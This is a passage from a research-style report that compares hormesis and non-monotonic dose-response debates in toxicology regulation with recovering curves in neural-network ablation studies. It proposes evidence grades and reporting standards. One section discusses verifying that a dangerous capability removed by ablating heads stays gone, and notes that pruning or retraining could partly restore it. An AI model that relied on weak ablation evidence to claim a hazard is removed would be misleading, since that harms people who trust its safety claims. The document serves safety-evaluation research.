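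Cook and Calabrese (2006), in *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, agree that stimulation can be harmful and that regulators should consider every effect of a realistic dose. But they argue that forcing exposure far below the beneficial range gives up a chance to prevent disease. They propose setting the limit below the dose at which harm begins for sensitive people, which would protect everyone else too. They acknowledge that about 20% of the high-risk cases examined showed no hormetic response. Calabrese also accepts that no single dose can give both ordinary and high-risk people the greatest benefit.

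Calabrese says that regulated industries became interested in hormesis mainly as a way to replace the linear model, which makes clean-up expensive. The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose responses. These financial interests don't make the counts wrong, but they are a good reason to want an independent group to repeat them.

### What regulators did

Regulators haven't made hormesis their default. According to Calabrese, the EPA sees the purpose of risk assessment as reducing the probability of harm, so it would leave out even a reproducible low-dose benefit. *Hormesis: implications for cancer risk assessment* (2006) describes another obstacle. Under cancer guidelines, the case for abandoning a straight line at low doses depends on how a substance causes cancer (its "mode of action"), and a hormetic curve alone is generally not enough.

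The sharpest conflict has been over radiation. In 2015 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received three petitions to stop basing its radiation limits on the linear no-threshold model, partly on the grounds that low doses might be harmless or beneficial. The commission refused in August 2021 because it found that the petitioners had not given an adequate basis for dropping the model, which national and international advisory bodies still supported. Calabrese (2022) continued to argue in *Linear non-threshold (LNT) fails numerous toxicological stress tests* that the model has important limitations for all outcomes at low doses.

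In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the model, along with the related principle of keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The executive order described the model as lacking a sound scientific basis and set an 18-month deadline for final rules, which fell in November 2026. The order didn't repeal the old limits, which apply until a final rule replaces them. Anyone citing the US limits should check which version is in force.

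The commission had required the petitioners to prove that the model was wrong, whereas the order assumed it was. That reverses the burden of proof before any new review of the evidence, and when the evidence can't decide between two models, the outcome depends largely on who bears that burden.

#### EFSA's procedure

EFSA set hormesis aside in 2021 because its job is to assess the safety of food, not the benefits of chemicals. For other non-monotonic curves, More and colleagues recommend a procedure that depends on where the curve turns and what it measures, such as an apical effect (an outcome in the whole organism, like a tumour) or an early molecular change.

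| Where the turn is | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|
| At the high-dose end | Set the limit in the usual way, because it depends on lower doses |
| At the low-dose end, in an apical effect | Look for support from further experiments and for a mechanism; if the low-dose effect is harmful, base the limit on it |
| At the low-dose end, in an early or intermediate effect | Find out whether the effect leads to an apical one, ideally through a known chain of events and by a measurable amount |
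| The same, but with the link to harm unknown | Do more tests, using methods that need fewer animals where possible |

Tropane alkaloids, which slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at high ones, are simple to regulate under this procedure. EFSA based its limit on the highest dose that didn't slow the heart, so the limit guards against both effects.

DEHP, a plastic softener, is a harder case because the evidence concerns testosterone, which is an intermediate measure. More and colleagues found a biologically plausible reversal in DEHP's effect on testosterone after birth. But a rise in testosterone and a fall in testosterone could lead to different kinds of harm, each with its own monotonic curve. They recommend further evaluation before deciding what the finding means for DEHP's limit.

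### Whether to require a mechanism

More and colleagues say that assessors need to understand the mechanism behind a turn in an apical effect to judge whether it is plausible. The Food Packaging Forum objects that this makes new observations depend on what biologists already know, when the purpose of an experiment is to find out more. In its letter, the Forum quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote of plausibility in 1965 that "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand". After a public consultation that drew comments from 25 parties, EFSA removed the words "biological plausibility" from the opinion's title (EFSA consultation report, 2021), but it kept the request for a mechanism in the final text.

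Supporters of hormesis make the same complaint for nearly the opposite purpose. Thayer and colleagues would reserve the word "hormesis" for cases where the underlying biology is understood. Cook and Calabrese call this a double standard, since doctors adopted vaccines and penicillin before anyone fully understood how they worked. They also deny that the mechanisms are unknown. By 2015 Calabrese had published mechanisms for 400 hormetic responses, though the hormesis database held about 9,000 responses by then.

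The Food Packaging Forum wants regulators to take low-dose harm more seriously, and Cook and Calabrese want them to consider low-dose benefits. Both are right that a well-replicated turn isn't doubtful just because nobody can explain it. A mechanism matters more when someone wants to apply the finding to a new dose, species or group of people, because it gives a reason to expect the same result there. It therefore makes sense to accept a well-replicated turn without a known mechanism, but to ask for one before relying on the turn in untested conditions.

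### The missing count for ablation curves

Interpretability researchers have examples but no count like Calabrese and Baldwin's. Reports of self-repair and recovering curves come from tasks and models that researchers chose, sometimes because something had already looked odd. The closest figure to a frequency comes from *Through the Looking Glass*, which found that 11% to 28% of changed predictions reverted, based on fewer than 40 predictions per model.

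Even if a test for a turn detects 80% of real turns and gives a false alarm on 5% of curves that don't turn, it is hard to know how far to trust a positive result without the base rate of real turns.

| Share of all curves that really turn | Chance that a positive result is right | Chance after a second, independent positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 37% | 90% | 99% |

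If turns are rare, a single positive result is about as likely to be wrong as right. Replication largely solves this, but only if the second test can't repeat the first one's mistake. Testing on new prompts protects against an unlucky sample, but not against a stand-in value that favours the right answer every time.

A proper count would take fairly little work. Researchers could list published circuits with usable code, fix one set of removal orders, replacement values and outcome measures, and run the same series of ablations on every circuit. They would also have to report how many circuits they excluded and why, since the argument over 11% and 34.7% was entirely about the denominator.

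Mushak's complaint about searching instead of testing also applies to compensation. Some components will always contribute more after an ablation, so a researcher who labels the largest increases "backups" is certain to find some. In the IOI circuit, three heads received that label although they hardly respond to the loss of the name movers. A search like this produces candidates, which the researcher then needs to confirm on other prompts with the freezing and matched-ablation tests described earlier.

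Compensation also risks becoming a default explanation, as Calabrese wants hormesis to be. If removing a proposed circuit hardly affects the task, its discoverer can always suggest that other components took over. Without a freezing test to check this, people could defend any circuit that way, including a wrong one.

### Letting the stakes set the burden of proof

The evidence needed for a decision depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability that a turn is real, L the loss from ignoring a real one and C the cost of acting on a false one, it is worth acting when

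p × L > C

If ignoring a real turn would do 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, then a delay is justified whenever the turn has more than a 2% chance of being real. A turn with a 46% chance of being real would then be a strong reason to postpone a release, but poor support for a published claim about how the model works.

#### Claims that a dangerous behaviour is gone

Suppose a developer removes heads from a model to stop it from helping with a dangerous task. The intact model succeeds in 40% of attempts. The success rate falls to 1% with 20 heads removed, but rises to 12% with 30 removed. The developer plans to release the version with 20 removed.

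EFSA asks which end of the curve turns, but here the developer needs to know how close the turn is to the released version. It is close, so if someone later prunes the model to make it cheaper to run, the behaviour could partly return, even though pruning only removes more components. A bump at two or three heads would matter less, unless later training could partly restore what the developer removed. The developer should therefore test some versions with slightly more and slightly less removed, and some after further training.

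The distinction between intermediate and apical effects is just as useful. A lower logit for a harmful word is an intermediate effect, while the apical effect is whether the model can complete the dangerous task, including for users who rephrase the request or try many times. A developer who has measured only logits doesn't know whether the behaviour is gone. Even if the model fails at the task in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

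For this kind of claim, a turn near the released setting should count against the developer even before anyone has replicated or explained it. The developer can then run the tests that could rule it out, or make a weaker claim, such as "success fell from 40% to 1% under these conditions". Outsiders shouldn't have to prove the mechanism first, because they often can't ablate the model themselves.

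#### Claims that a circuit explains a task

A mistake usually does less harm when the claim is scientific. A turn doesn't refute a circuit by itself, but it does limit what the researcher can claim. A researcher who has shown only that the circuit can perform the task on its own can still say so. The stronger claim, that the circuit explains how the model performs the task, should cover what happens when parts of it are missing, so a researcher who makes that claim should explain the turn or admit that they can't yet.

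If components outside the circuit cause the curve to turn, the researcher can keep the circuit and narrow the claim. For example, the IOI circuit still describes how GPT-2 small finds the right name, but not what the other 118 heads do once the circuit is removed.

### Four grades of claim

The following scale is this report's proposal, and no standards body or research group has adopted it. It separates claims that ablation papers often conflate.

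| Grade | Evidence needed | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn observed | A series with a fixed order; a significant difference from the closest declining curve, paired by prompt; no dependence on a single unconfirmed step | Reporting the turn for that order and replacement value; delaying a safety claim that it would undermine |
| 2. Turn replicated | The same procedure, fixed in advance, on fresh prompts and templates and with a second replacement value | Treating the turn as a property of that model on that task |
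| 3. Located in named components | Components chosen on separate prompts; blocking or freezing them removes the turn, and doing the same to matched components doesn't | Saying which components the turn depends on |
| 4. Mechanism confirmed by intervention | A stated mechanism that correctly predicts the curve's shape under a new intervention, where rival explanations predict something else | Predicting the effect of removals that nobody has tried, within the range where the mechanism holds |

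Grade 3 requires knowing that a component matters, and grade 4 also requires knowing why. For example, freezing a head can show that a rise depends on it, but the researcher still has to weaken the earlier component gradually to tell whether the head is a backup or a counterweight.

Grades do not measure how widely a finding applies, so a grade 4 result in one small model may not hold in other models.

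The cases described earlier get fairly modest grades on this scale. In GPT-2 small, the recovery between removing 26 heads and removing all 144 is at grade 1. Shi and colleagues saw a similar recovery when removing edges, but not when they used zeros as the replacement value, so the recovery doesn't meet the requirement for a second replacement value. The small gain in Pythia-1B after its retrieval heads are removed has some of the evidence for grade 3, since freezing the later responses turned the gain into a clear loss. But Gupta and colleagues used only zero ablation, so the finding doesn't fully meet grade 2. When a finding has good evidence for a higher grade but misses a requirement for a lower one, a paper should report both.

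The caffeine experiment in mice comes closer to grade 4, because blocking the stimulating process left the steady decline that the explanation predicts. Only the cause of the slowing remains uncertain.

### What to report

A paper that reports a turn, or relies on the absence of one, should give:

- the model, the task, and the number of prompts and templates
- the unit removed, the order of removal and how the researcher chose it
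- each replacement value, with the scores of the intact and fully ablated networks
- the score of every prompt at every step, as a data file
- the position and size of the turn, with the result of the paired test
- the results of matched random removals
- every circuit, order, replacement value and outcome measure tried, including those that gave no turn
- the grade claimed, and any check for that grade or a lower one that failed or that nobody ran
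- for a safety claim, the rate of the dangerous behaviour itself at the released setting and on either side of it, with the number of attempts.

Most of this takes little extra work, because the researcher already has the numbers. Publishing series that decline steadily will probably be the hardest habit to establish, because few people find them interesting. Without them, nobody can calculate how common turns are, so the next researcher to find one won't know whether it is unusual.
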